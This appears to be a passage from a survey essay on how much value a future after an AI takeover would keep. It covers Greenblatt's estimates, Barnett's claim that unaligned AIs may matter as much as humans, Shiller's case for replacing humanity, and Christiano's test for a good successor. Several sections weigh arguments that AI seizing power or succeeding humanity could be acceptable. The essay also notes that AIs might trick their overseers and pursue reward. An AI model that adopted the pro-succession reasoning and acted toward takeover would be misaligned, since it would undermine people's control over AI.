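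Even if he is right that the altruists would get more than half, it doesn't follow that humans would keep two thirds of the value, the more optimistic reading of his human figure. He says resources used in other ways "take a steep discount", although they retain some value through trade and through good things that happen without anyone optimizing for them. Suppose they are worth a tenth as much as resources used exactly as he would wish. If half of all computation went to altruists who agreed with him perfectly, humans would keep 0.50 + 0.05 = 55% of the value. To reach two thirds, the altruists would need at least 63% of computation, and more if they disagreed with him. A smaller discount would lower that share.

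On what the altruists would consider good, Greenblatt expects substantial convergence among morally thoughtful humans toward views like his, which he describes as "utilitarian-ish". He sees a moderate argument for this even without evidence, since other humans who reflect might end up in a similar position. He also cares less about any of his preferences that vary by chance among people who reflect carefully, so some disagreements would matter little to him. He adds in his answer to Neyman that the "basin" of values close enough to his own is probably relatively large, and that small differences aren't that bad.

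This is the opposite of the fragility of value, but Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky that most of the possible value lies in worlds optimized for something like his idealized values. He disagrees about how close the people in charge must be to those values, and he gives no measure of closeness that would let anyone check. His answer also concerns humanity in general. He says he would care much less about putting a particular coalition in control of AI if he placed no value on what it would do with the resources.

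### Why an AI would keep less, but more than nothing

Greenblatt's one ninth applies only to AIs that acquire most power. In his answer to Neyman, he writes that such AIs are presumably seriously misaligned with their creators, since humans evidently failed to give them preferences that would keep them from seizing control. He could value an AI at more than a ninth if he judged it before knowing whether it would seize power, as in the earlier example of 100 imperfectly aligned AIs.

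In the forum comments, Greenblatt also expects current training methods to leave AIs with "somewhat messed up and complex and specific values", which might make them indifferent to what we care about. He says he has no comparable argument about humans. He doesn't count selfishness against AIs in particular, because humans may be just as selfish or morally thoughtless. The retained fraction is a ratio, so an equal proportional loss on both sides doesn't change it. If half of the resources in each future went to selfish uses with no value, humans would keep a third and the AI an eighteenth, but the fraction would still be 1/6.

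One ninth is probably an average over very unequal cases. When someone in the thread argued that the value of AI control could well be negative, Greenblatt answered that he mostly expected an AI's own goals to produce approximately no value, with some chance of some value. He added in the forum comments that two agents who both try to maximize good experiences may still disagree about which experiences are best, so one agent's use of a given amount of computation could easily be worth 100 times less by the other's standards, and maybe less still.

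Suppose, for illustration, that an AI with humanlike values would keep two thirds of the value and any other AI would keep one hundredth. The average would then be one ninth if about 15% of the AIs that seize power have humanlike values. Soares's table gives every good outcome under misaligned AI a probability below 0.5%, so it can't produce such an average. On these figures, Greenblatt and Soares would agree that the typical AI future is nearly worthless but disagree about how often exceptions occur. Neither has evidence that could settle whether the rate is 15% or a fraction of 1%.

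Greenblatt thinks AI welfare adds little to either side of the comparison. He told Neyman that he cares about it, but he expects the welfare of minds that perform labor to make up a tiny fraction of all the good and bad in the future. He expects the welfare of AIs before humans become totally obsolete to make up an even smaller fraction. His concern is therefore mostly deontological, based on what we owe such minds rather than on totals. He also thinks AIs would probably fare worse under a misaligned AI than under humans.

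### How trade could add value

To see how acausal trade could produce gains, suppose that an AI controls our universe and wants only paperclips, wherever they are. A civilization that it can never contact wants happy minds, wherever they are. The AI would create some happy minds here if it expected the civilization to make paperclips in return, and if it valued those paperclips more than the resources it gave up. The civilization would reason in the same way.

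Both sides need a reason to prefer the exchange. An AI that gives up one galaxy of paperclips here to get one elsewhere gains nothing. Replying to Neyman and others in the thread, Greenblatt suggests the gains could come from the two sides valuing universes differently. When adding up value across many universes, a distant civilization might give ours more weight than whoever controls it does. To take invented numbers, suppose the AI and the civilization each value a unit of resources in the other's universe as much as three in their own. If the AI uses ten units for happy minds and the civilization uses ten for paperclips, each gives up ten units and gains the equivalent of thirty.

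Whether this is also a gain for us depends on our own weights. Someone who wants happy minds and counts both universes equally sees ten units of them appear here and ten disappear there. The retained fraction for our universe rises by up to ten percentage points, but the total value of the two universes stays the same. For that person, trade adds value overall only when one side gives up less than the other gains. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* mentions a case that probably fits, in which powerful aliens that the AI meets in this universe, or distant agents trading acausally, compensate it for keeping humans alive. Sparing a few billion people would take very little of the AI's resources but barely raise the retained fraction, so the 10% must come from much larger concessions.

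One person in the thread argued that trade must dominate because our universe is small, so most of the good or harm done by a civilization descended from ours would come from its influence on everything outside it. Greenblatt replied, under Neyman's question, that size alone doesn't matter. What others will offer depends on how much they care about what happens to our resources, so if our universe matters little to everyone, the direct value and the value from trade shrink together. Trade is worth more than the direct value only if others care more about our universe than its owner does, which he considers reasonably likely.

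Some of the conditions for trade may not hold at all. An AI that cares only about its own region has nothing to gain from trading with anyone outside it. An AI that doesn't regard distant choices as linked to its own would see no reason to trade. The potential partners must also exist, want something the AI can provide and be able to predict it well enough. A figure such as 10% has to account for the chance that any of these conditions fails, and for how much a successful trade would achieve.

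Threats could cancel some of these gains. In a commitment race, agents hurry to bind themselves to a demand or threat before others do, and they may end up carrying out threats that benefit nobody. Greenblatt is relatively optimistic that this destroys less value than trade creates, since carrying out a threat wastes resources. He thinks an agent can probably protect itself with a simple advance commitment to act as though it had always made commitments the right way, once it understands what that way would have been. He doesn't think this obviously works, but he expects it to work well enough in practice.

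He finds it unlikely that more than 5% of usable resources, weighted by how much we care about them, would be lost to extortion, and he guesses that the gains from trade are larger. He calls himself "wildly uncertain" about both figures. If both futures gained 10% from trade and lost 5% to extortion, the fraction would be 0.16 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.22 on the first reading. Whether an AI would trade at all matters more than the gap between the two guesses, because without any trade on the AI's side the fraction would be about half as large.

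### What a sizeable fraction would change

Neyman later gave his own estimates in a quick take that assigns no value to a future after an AI takeover. He put the chance of avoiding takeover at 75% and the chance of an extremely good future, if there is no takeover, at 20%. He thinks most of the value lies in the extremely good futures. Raising the first probability by one percentage point is then worth 0.2% of the value of the best outcome, and raising the second by one point is worth 0.75%.

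The weight on avoiding takeover would fall if an AI future kept a sizeable share of the value. A future without takeover is worth 0.2 on average in Neyman's units. An AI future that kept 28% of that would be worth about 0.055, which would lower the weight on avoiding takeover from 0.2 to roughly 0.145. The weight on the second probability would stay at 0.75, so Neyman's main point, that too little safety work aims at the second probability, would become slightly stronger. He notes that someone who thought takeover 90% likely would probably disagree with him. For that person the second weight would be only 0.1, so avoiding takeover would come first even if the AI future kept 28%.

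A fraction above zero also gives people a reason to care about the values of an AI that nobody controls. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* argues that a lot of additional value is at stake whether or not humans keep control. Greenblatt thinks influencing the preferences of AIs that will seize power could have extremely large effects, though smaller than those of keeping humans in charge. Humans who stay in charge can always build AIs with the preferences they want later, and he expects people who share his outlook to have substantial power among those humans.

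## The view that the two futures may be equally valuable

Greenblatt wrote his forum comments in reply to Matthew Barnett, who thinks that a civilization of unaligned AIs could plausibly be worth as much as a human one. Barnett argued for this view in April 2024 in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* and defended it in discussions with people who work on alignment. He gives no retained fraction, but his position implies that a fraction around 1 is plausible for a total utilitarian and that a fraction above 1 is possible.

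Barnett considers what alignment work is worth under three moral views. Total utilitarians who care most about the distant future want the cosmos to fill with happy beings. Species preservationists want humanity to continue, whatever the utilitarian total. Other people care mainly about those who are alive now or soon will be. Barnett doubts the value of alignment only for total utilitarians. He thinks it is clearly valuable to the other two groups, because AIs that share human preferences would share our wish not to die. He rejects preservationism as a form of speciesism and finds the other two views the most compelling.

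### Preferences satisfied either way

Suppose that in one future a billion AIs build cathedrals for humans, in another a billion AIs build enormous antennas that no human asked for, and both groups are building what they want to build. If both get equal satisfaction from their work, a total utilitarian has no reason to prefer either future. Alignment work changes what the AIs want, but it doesn't obviously change how fully their desires are satisfied.

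Barnett offers this only as a first pass. He thinks it could fail if aligned AIs are more likely than unaligned ones to be conscious or to want to create other conscious beings.

Barnett suspects that many people dismiss the AI future because they picture a paperclip maximizer, and he cites a poll of his Twitter followers as support. But an AI with a pointless goal could still enjoy achieving it. Barnett thinks a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch is, in itself, not much worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip, yet utilitarians still count the pleasure the watch brings.

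Barnett's main evidence that consciousness is common comes from animals. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in both lines, it probably isn't a rare accident. He adds that most theories of consciousness explain it by how a mind processes information, which a machine could imitate. He also expects developers to train aligned and unaligned AIs on much the same data, so he sees little reason for only the aligned ones to be conscious.

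The octopus is weaker evidence than it looks, because octopuses and humans both evolved. An alignment researcher in the discussion pointed out that evolution had to fit learning and thinking into a single brain, where pleasure and pain may help an animal learn. Developers train an AI by adjusting it from outside, and it never receives its training score as an input it could experience. The researcher gave about a 20% chance that something like this makes felt pleasure and pain unnecessary for AIs, and called the number "very made-up". Another commenter thought the octopus would not persuade people who see intelligence as just the ability to achieve goals, because they regard joy and curiosity as goals humans have, not as part of what lets humans achieve them.

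Barnett's point about similar training holds despite both objections, because whatever makes unaligned AIs unconscious would probably do the same to aligned ones. But it doesn't make the two futures equally valuable, because humans who knew their AIs were unconscious could decide to build conscious minds, while unconscious AIs might have no reason to. The comparison therefore depends mostly on who would want to create conscious beings.

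### Human control and utilitarian goals

Some humans are total utilitarians, so an AI that shared human preferences would presumably give some weight to filling the universe with good lives. Barnett accepts this but thinks the weight would be small, because people rarely show a strong wish to add conscious beings to the world, apart from having children, which is becoming less common. When people do create such beings, the most common motive is to use them for something else, as farmers do with animals.

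Many human intuitions also conflict with total utilitarianism. Most people want to keep wild habitats natural, even if intervention would make animals better off. AIs without this attachment could build data centers on protected land and run immense numbers of conscious minds there. Barnett also notes that, as far as he knows, no country has tried the coercive measures to raise birth rates that a strict total utilitarian might favor. AIs that learned from human writing would have human moral concepts but might lack some of these reservations, so they could be more utilitarian than we are. In 2024, he guessed that OpenAI's GPT-4 was already more utilitarian than the average human, in a meaningful sense.

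He also expects that humans with aligned AI would mostly spend the proceeds on their own consumption. Whether the AIs doing the work were conscious would then depend on which kind of AI produced goods most cheaply, and that would be about the same whether humans or unaligned AIs were in control.

Barnett concludes that alignment work has "unclear value, plausibly approximately neutral" for total utilitarians. He still thinks an AI takeover that killed everyone alive would be terrible, and he supports useful alignment work for the sake of living people. He opposes long delays to AI. Drawing on a model by the economist Chad Jones, he thinks delay would probably hurt the present generation if AI carried less than a one-in-three chance of extinction, because people would die waiting for the medicine it could bring. Jones's results depend heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops making people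 better off, and on whether AI lengthens lives.

### The exchange with Greenblatt

Greenblatt replied that Barnett was comparing the wrong things. He argues that nearly all value comes from deliberate efforts to create it, and that the welfare of AIs that happen to enjoy running a factory therefore hardly matters in either future.

Barnett first accepted Greenblatt's summary of his view, that he expected most value to come from the minds of AI workers, but then withdrew his agreement. He said he had only meant to explain how AIs would come to be conscious. He wanted to compare consumption, in which he included any use of resources to satisfy someone's preferences. If an AI uses its computation to make itself intensely happy, he saw no reason to count that for less than the same happiness given to another AI out of kindness.

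This is a fair reply, since a utilitarian doesn't care about motives. Greenblatt answered that selfishness produces too few minds. There are about ten billion humans, and our galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, so dividing this galaxy alone equally would give each person at least ten. Someone who cares only about their own happiness has no reason to create anyone else to enjoy those stars. The resources would produce great value only if one mind's happiness could keep growing with its wealth, a possibility neither of them discussed.

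For AIs, Greenblatt thought the answer was less clear and depended on what selfishness means for them. An AI that copied itself freely could have very many selves to satisfy. But he thought current training methods probably produce AIs that want certain outcomes in the world and have no preferences about their own experiences. Barnett argued that if alignment makes a few billion people extremely rich, a much larger population of poorer unaligned AIs might have more welfare in total. Greenblatt considered both amounts negligible compared with the value that deliberate effort could produce, and he wasn't convinced that there would be more AIs than humans.

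An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the retained fraction. Suppose that in both futures 90% of resources go to self-interested uses and 10% to altruistic ones, and that a unit of resources used by human altruists is worth 1. The table gives the retained fraction for different values of a unit put to the other uses, assuming that self-interested AIs get as much welfare from a unit of resources as self-interested humans do.

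| Value of a unit used selfishly | AI altruists' unit worth 0 | Worth 1/6 | Worth 1 | Worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.18 |

If selfish uses are worth a thousandth as much as altruistic ones, as Greenblatt's view suggests, the fraction of value the AI future keeps depends almost entirely on what the AI altruists create. If selfish uses are worth half as much, the AI future keeps more than 80% of the value even when its altruists create nothing worthwhile. But if selfish AIs feel nothing, the AI future is worth only what its altruists create, and if they create nothing worthwhile, it is worth nothing.

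The exchange established that the welfare of AI workers isn't the main question, and Barnett no longer rests his case on it, but it didn't show that humans would do better. Greenblatt only summarized his reasons for preferring human control, and said the considerations he gave didn't amount to a clear and strong case for valuing unaligned AI less. Barnett asked why humans should be more inclined to reflect, and why it would matter if reflection led them to spend more on altruism and less on themselves. Greenblatt thought a comment section was the wrong place to work this out, and offered to put anyone whose career choice depended on it in touch with someone who could explain his view.

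### Keeping values or drawing new ones

The alignment researcher who doubted Barnett's argument about consciousness also argued for human control. In the researcher's example, there are a million possible sets of values that use human moral concepts. Humans hold a thousand of them, including the researcher's own, and an aligned AI weights each equally, so the researcher's values get a thousandth of the total weight. An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the million. If it draws S sets, the chance that the researcher's are among them is S in a million, and if they are, they get 1/S of the weight. Their expected weight is therefore one in a million, whatever S is, which makes the aligned AI a thousand times better by the researcher's standards.

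The factor of a thousand depends on the assumed numbers, but the general point is that anyone who knows some people share their values should, other things being equal, prefer keeping the present mixture of values to drawing a new one. Barnett replied that the same argument counts against the next generation of humans, whose values nobody yet knows, and that utilitarianism barely existed as a doctrine 500 or 1,000 years ago. The researcher agreed that a future generation that glorified war and slavery would be bad news, but expected to have much more in common with future humans than with unaligned AIs.

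Barnett's better reply was that conscious beings would often arrive at utilitarianism because creating many good experiences is a simple aim, much as many civilizations might build pyramids because a pyramid is a simple structure. If AIs arrived at it as often as humans do, the model would give no advantage to human control. The researcher doubted that simplicity explains why some humans are utilitarians. Pleasure, pain and empathy seem to be part of the explanation, and AIs may lack any of them. Barnett pointed out that utilitarianism seems, anecdotally, more common among autistic people, who he said have less of the kind of empathy that involves sharing others' emotions. The researcher answered that nearly all humans have at least some of this empathy, so differences among humans are little evidence about a mind with none.

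Several of Barnett's other considerations could also support the opposite conclusion. AIs that don't share our attachment to wilderness might not share our compassion either, and they might care more or less about reproduction than humans do. Barnett denied that the two sides were equally strong but didn't go through the cases. The objection still seems right to me as a matter of method, because a list of ways AIs could be better is evidence only if the ways they could be worse are fewer or less likely.

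The two of them also meant different things by "unaligned". Barnett had in mind the AIs that companies would build if all alignment researchers quit tomorrow. Engineers would still train these models on human feedback, because customers want docile and helpful systems. He compared the AIs to employees, who don't share their employer's preferences but usually do the job and fit into the surrounding culture. The researcher said that such a world would count as fairly successful alignment, and might agree with Barnett about it. Greenblatt's estimate of one ninth applies to AIs that have acquired most power, which are probably worse than typical AIs.

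Barnett insisted that his claim was modest. He put the probability that alignment work is harmful on a total utilitarian view at more than 30%, and perhaps more than 40%, and said that a 60% chance of AIs being less utilitarian than humans was compatible with what he had written. These are probabilities about which future is better, and they don't measure how much better it is. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the AI future is worth a tenth of the human one. For the two to be equally valuable on average, the AI future would have to be worth 2.35 times as much as the human one in the other 40% of cases (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 2.35 = 1). Barnett's reason why it could be worth more is that AIs might pack more valuable experience into each unit of matter than human brains can. But humans with aligned AI could build such minds too, if they wanted to.

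### Later versions of the argument

Later in April 2024, Barnett wrote in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that he was less worried than most people in his circle, partly because he thought unaligned AIs and humans had comparable moral value. He justified this only briefly, citing physicalist theories of consciousness, which treat consciousness as a product of physical processes.

In 2025 Barnett addressed the usual argument for delaying AI, which is that delay loses only a little time, so even a small reduction in existential risk is worth a long wait. He repeated that the argument requires a separate reason to think the AIs' civilization would be worth less than ours, and he allowed that such a reason could exist. Someone might argue that AIs won't be conscious, will cause immense suffering, or will be less utilitarian than humans. He said he had rarely seen anyone argue carefully for these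 claims, and he concluded that most supporters of delay were relying on a preference for the human species.

Some of his critics accepted that description. One was happy to value the continuation of human civilization over that of AIs that had killed everyone. Others said they could judge a future only by their own values, which they shared far more with other humans than with an arbitrary AI. Barnett answered that the AIs wouldn't be arbitrary, since human data and training methods would shape them. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the standard arguments to see how partial those arguments sound.

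The comparison with nationality is an objection to people who claim to be impartial. It has less force against people who don't, and Barnett agreed that his argument doesn't apply to them. The comparison also doesn't show that the human future and the AI future are equally valuable. He argued that without evidence about AI goals we should suspend judgment, because the AI civilization could be much better or much worse than ours. He said that the 2025 argument didn't depend on the two having about equal expected value, though he found it plausible that they do. This is the closest he comes to giving an estimate.

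A strict total utilitarian, though, would need a more precise estimate than "about equal". If the AI future kept 99% of the value, preventing a takeover would still save 1% of the value of the cosmos, which would far outweigh the welfare of everyone now alive. Barnett avoids this conclusion because he combines impartial concern for future beings with a special attachment to people who already exist. Since he thinks the long-run comparison is unclear, he bases his decision on the interests of living people. He estimates that a ten-year pause would lead to about 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population, if AI could otherwise have prevented them. In his example, the pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. One critic accepted that, on those numbers, a pause would be a bad choice for anyone who gave future people no weight, but expected it to reduce the risk by much more.

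### Replacing humanity on purpose

Greenblatt pointed out that if Barnett is right that humans would spend little on creating good lives, both futures leave an enormous amount of value unused. The best course might then be to persuade humanity to hand most resources to an AI successor built to have moral views that people broadly accept as reasonable.

The philosopher Derek Shiller had already argued for something similar in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness, and that leaving out our vices, such as cruelty and irrational bias, will be comparatively easy. Most people agree that it would be wrong to make future generations much worse off for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice also changes which people exist. Shiller argues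 that if we accept this, it is hard to deny that we should make future generations much better off when that requires only a small sacrifice from us. Artificial creatures could have far better lives than humans and need fewer resources, so he concludes that we should let our species die out and leave the resources to them.

He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would end through ordinary generational replacement or by dwindling, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty and says only that it would be the good and decent thing to do.

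Shiller considers the objection that human imperfections give our lives depth. He replies that designers could give artificial minds whatever limitations make a life better, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right ones. He also considers the suggestion that we could improve ourselves instead, and answers that it is probably easier to design a good life from scratch than to repair a body that wasn't designed for repair. Even a perfected human would need a lot of food and space. If humans matter for the sake of diversity, he thinks a small number of them would be enough.

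Shiller acknowledges that readers may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that we will ever create artificial minds or know that we had, argue that humans have something valuable that nobody can replicate, or hold that we owe future generations little. He calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could know. This doubt is also the most damaging to his argument, because replacing humanity with minds that turned out to feel nothing would lose everything he wants to gain.

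Even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't support a high estimate for unaligned AI. He assumes that the designers get the minds they intend, which is what alignment researchers are trying to make possible. He also compares artificial creatures with biological humans sharing the Earth. In the aligned future the other authors imagine, humans could fill distant galaxies with the same happy artificial minds and stay alive themselves.

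One of Barnett's readers made a related argument for alignment, that an aligned civilization could still let AIs spread through the universe with their own values if that turned out to be good, whereas a takeover can't be undone. Barnett replied that this argument favors the human species, because each generation is replaced by the next anyway. Greenblatt added that keeping the choice open is useful only if those who make it are likely to choose reasonably.

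In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog argues that we should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their priorities in response to moral arguments, but only after people have aligned and tested them. In contrast, *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns that many people who develop AI lean toward utilitarianism, unlike the wider public, and might risk human extinction for a cosmos full of blissful AIs. This objection to letting a small group with unusual values make the choice would hold even if the AIs' lives were as good as the group hoped.

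## The view that it depends on which AI takes control

Soares, Greenblatt and Barnett mostly discuss what an unaligned AI would typically do with the universe. Christiano thinks the answer could differ greatly from one AI to another, and that we ought to find out which ones we could be happy with. In a 2018 post, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, called this question his best guess for the highest-impact one in moral philosophy, because it was urgent and few people had worked on it. He also discussed it that year in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

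Christiano writes that, if forced to guess, he would say an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms recovers 25% of the expected value we lose by failing to align it. He adds that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. The figure most naturally means a retained fraction of about 0.25, averaged over the unaligned AIs we might build. He may instead mean what we could recover by choosing the AI carefully, in which case an AI that nobody chose would be worth less.

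### Unaligned AIs with good goals

Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, whether or not it succeeds. In his example, an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its user likes them is still aligned, even though the user prefers oranges. By the same definition, an AI that pursues its own purposes is unaligned even if we would admire those purposes, so an unaligned AI can in principle be good.

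He disagrees with two common reactions to this possibility. Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, and he told the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, that this view is fairly common among machine-learning researchers and academics. Alignment researchers tend to dismiss it, and he often hears the opposite view from them, that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He thinks neither side has engaged with how hard the moral question is.

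He traces the first reaction to a comparison between AIs and children, and says it would be just as accurate to compare them with companies. Optimists imagine AIs spreading through the universe and making some strange equivalent of art, but he finds it equally realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading the same way and maximizing some strange equivalent of profit. That outcome might be valuable in itself, but it isn't obviously so. He considers neither comparison remotely accurate.

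Barnett quotes this passage in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* and answers that AIs with seemingly random goals could still be conscious. Christiano had allowed for that, since he distinguishes being a creature whose suffering matters from having preferences whose satisfaction we would regard as good. An automated PepsiCo could have the first property without the second. Christiano thinks the second matters most for the long-run future, and he told a reader that the preferences of the AI we build are "way more important than its experience".

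He also doubts that an accidental overlap between an AI's goals and ours would make us happy with its future. If the AI wants many copies of some object, and the objects turn out to be conscious and enjoy themselves, we probably still won't get much value, because nobody is trying to produce it. Greenblatt makes the same argument against counting the welfare of AI workers. One reader replied that no single agent may end up in charge, and the future could instead contain artificial life with inconsistent preferences and worthwhile experiences. Although nobody would be aiming for good experiences in that world either, they wouldn't be optimized away.

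Christiano worries that people will confuse the two properties. Developers will be able to make AIs that look sympathetic, and an AI like the automated PepsiCo could be better than humans at seeming human, so anyone who objected to giving it power would look like a moral monster. In the interview, he expected society to worry much more about bigotry toward AIs than about what they want. Wiblin compared AIs with pigs, saying he wants pigs to have good lives but doesn't want to give them a share of the economy to direct. Christiano agreed that someone could think it terrible to mistreat AIs and also terrible to give them more authority over the world. But he thought public debate would fail to separate the two questions, because most people connect moral concern so closely with self-determination.

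### What the 10% comparison means

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. He is mostly asking whether we would appreciate what the successor does with the other stars and galaxies, not what would happen to people on Earth.

If extinction is worth 0 and the aligned future is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to retain at least 90% of the value. Greenblatt's estimate for a typical unaligned AI is far below that, and so is the average implied by Christiano's own guess of 25%.

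The comparison sets a threshold for a good successor but leaves open how many AIs would meet it. If every unaligned AI retained 0.25 of the future's value, the average would be 0.25 and none would be a good successor. The average would be the same if a quarter of them retained all the value and the rest retained none. Christiano's advice to look for the boundary between good and bad successors makes most sense if reality is closer to the second case. An AI that falls short of the threshold could be worth anything from 0.89 down to far below zero.

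The 10% isn't his forecast of the risk from AI either. If attempts at alignment fail half the time and a failure is still worth 0.2, where success is worth 1, then an attempt is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Any successor known to be worth more than 0.6 would be a better choice. An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues on similar grounds that handing decisions to AIs only has to be better than the future we would otherwise get, which is likely to be highly suboptimal.

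Some people's willingness to take such a trade depends on more than the value of the two futures. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that trying to build a worthy AI successor makes sense if extinction is nearly inevitable. But it rejects choosing one because it would be "better", and prefers a future in which our actual descendants spread across the planets, even if they spread more slowly and produced less total value. Someone with this view could refuse Christiano's trade even for an AI whose retained fraction, in utilitarian terms, was above 1. Someone else could accept the trade for an AI that does little good here if, as in Christiano's thought experiment, agreeing to such trades brings benefits elsewhere.

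### Exchanging worlds with a simulated civilization

Christiano finds the golden rule very compelling, and not only because kindness tends to be repaid. He wants to help people who have little to offer him because he would have wanted the same in their place. He would also hesitate to let the people of Earth harm the people of Alpha Centauri, for the same reasons that one country shouldn't harm another. He suggests that our relationship with an AI we haven't built yet may be similar, since we have all the power only because we got here first. A "good cosmic citizen" might rather hand control to an alien AI than run a significant risk of extinction.

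This argument is strongest if the AI comes from the same range of possible civilizations as we do. To get such an AI, Christiano imagines the following procedure:

1. Start a simulation of Earth.
2. Wait, restarting when necessary, until evolution in the simulation produces human-level intelligence and a civilization.
3. When that civilization is slightly less mature than ours, show its people the real world and hand them control of it.

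One reader asked how a less mature civilization could be more powerful than us. Christiano answered that its people would run on computers, at perhaps a thousand times our speed, so they could soon overtake us. They would be safe from ecological collapse, and any AI they built wouldn't think much faster than they did. Our position would be like having found an efficient way to copy human minds into computers, except that the minds would belong to another civilization.

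If every civilization does this, each gives up its own world and gets a new one from somebody else's simulation. Christiano calls the result an interstellar shuffle and thinks it would be much better for everyone than accepting a 10% chance of extinction.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten civilizations have one world each, and each considers a world run by one of the others to be worth a fifth as much as a world it runs itself. If they all take the 10% risk, each can expect 0.9 from its own world and 0.9 × 9 × 0.2 = 1.62 from the others, a total of 2.52. If they trade places, each still runs one world and nobody takes the risk, so the total is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Trading places is better by the same ratio even if the civilizations see no value in one another's worlds. But it is better only for a civilization that cares what happens in all ten places. A civilization that cared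 only about its original world would refuse, because it could expect 0.9 from taking the risk and only 0.2 from trading.

The plan fails if some civilizations accept new worlds without giving up their own. Suppose ten "nice" civilizations are willing to hand over their worlds and ten "mean" ones are not. If everyone takes the 10% risk, the nice civilizations can expect to have nine worlds. If they hand their worlds to whatever evolves in their simulations, half of the recipients will be mean, and nice civilizations can expect to have only five. Christiano proposes testing the simulated civilization first and letting it out only if it would rather give control to a simulated alien civilization than risk extinction. If the test is reliable, nice civilizations will have all ten worlds.

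The test would take a lot of computation, since we would have to run about ten simulations if only one civilization in ten passed. Christiano thinks we could reduce this by simulating individuals or groups as they make the relevant decisions. He suggests we might never need to simulate more than 100,000 people at once to predict what the modern world would do.

Christiano also argues that the plan could appeal to someone who cares only about the results of their own actions. That person can't tell whether they are running the simulation or living in one that tests their kindness. If they are outside, creating the aliens may take a lot of resources, but if they are inside, trying to create them gets them out. He admits that the argument depends on how accurately the people running the simulation can judge intentions, and on whether a civilization could look nice and then defect.

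He calls the plan "completely insane" and a "hideously intractable" way to make an AI. He told Wiblin that nobody will run it, because we can't sample from exactly the range of outcomes that evolution could have produced. The plan is meant to persuade people who think no unaligned AI would be good that at least one kind would be, and so to raise the question of which others are.

### From simulated evolution to real AI

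Christiano explores which successors would be good by imagining small changes to the simulation. He asks whether life there would be worth less if the planets were 10% smaller, if we chose some of the chance events to favor life, or if a smaller population evolved over more generations. He has a weak intuition that none of these makes a big moral difference. If so, the good successors include more than exact reruns of Earth. But an AI trained on human text and rewarded for useful work differs from an evolved species by much more than these changes, and he doesn't say how quickly the value drops as the differences grow.

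Two participants in a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether aliens would be better successors than AIs that take over. One, who had spent perhaps one day thinking about the comparison, would be reasonably happy to leave the universe to aliens, and estimated that they would achieve 50–90% of the value of human control, compared with 10–30% for AIs that take over. This participant thought that aliens are in roughly the same position as we are, whereas training might produce AIs that trick their overseers and ruthlessly pursue reward. The other participant found this ranking bizarre, because AIs learn from our data and people will try to align them, while nothing connects aliens to our values. Even at 50–90%, aliens would mostly fall short of Christiano's pass mark unless handing over to them had some further benefit.

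Wiblin suggested a reason to expect a wider range of good successors. Someone who believes in objective moral facts might think humans have done better than average at discovering them, since many other agents might not even have the concept of morality. But getting this far would be an extraordinary coincidence if it were extremely unlikely, so another attempt would have a decent chance of producing something valuable. Christiano added that early moral mistakes matter little if a civilization is on the right path of reflection, so someone with these beliefs might accept successors quite a bit worse than humans. One weakness in Wiblin's argument is that only a species with a concept of morality could ask the question, so we would find ourselves among the successes even if nearly every attempt failed.

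### Direct and indirect benefits

A commenter distinguished directly good successors from indirectly good ones. A directly good successor does things in our part of the universe that are good by our values. An indirectly good one is worth handing control to because, by the reasoning behind acausal trade, doing so goes together with aligned AIs gaining control elsewhere. In the ten-worlds example, the benefit of trading places is entirely indirect. Each world's original owners consider its new use only a fifth as good as their own, so the retained fraction there is 0.2, but they still prefer the trade. An AI can therefore pass Christiano's 10% test without retaining 90% of the value of our universe.

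Christiano accepted the division and said he was weakly inclined to care more about the indirect group, although complicated questions in decision theory blur the line. The same commenter worried about counting one reason twice, since someone who values the aliens' wishes for their own sake, and also cooperates with them because of decision theory, could end up being too nice. Christiano replied that the golden rule is an intuition he has before he separates values from decision theory. If decision theory turned out to explain the intuition, the intuition would be weaker evidence about his values, but he might still endorse some double counting.

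### Objections to the argument

One reader thought that "unaligned but valuable" was a contradiction. They argued that anyone who would rather give the universe to a simulated civilization than accept a 10% risk of extinction presumably expects that civilization to be more or less friendly, which makes it aligned, whether or not anyone designed it to be. Another reader answered that Christiano uses "aligned" more narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. The first reader replied that an AI's intentions matter only because they help to predict what it does.

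The objection is mostly right about directly good successors, since we can only call them good by using our own values. Another reader suggested judging them by whether we could imagine wanting what the AI wants if only inessential facts about us were different, but had no good answer to which facts are essential. The objection fails for indirectly good successors, whose use of our universe we might not like much. Christiano's distinction also matters in practice, because working out which goals we would be glad to see an AI pursue is a different task from making an AI that follows our wishes, and he thinks it could be much easier or much harder.

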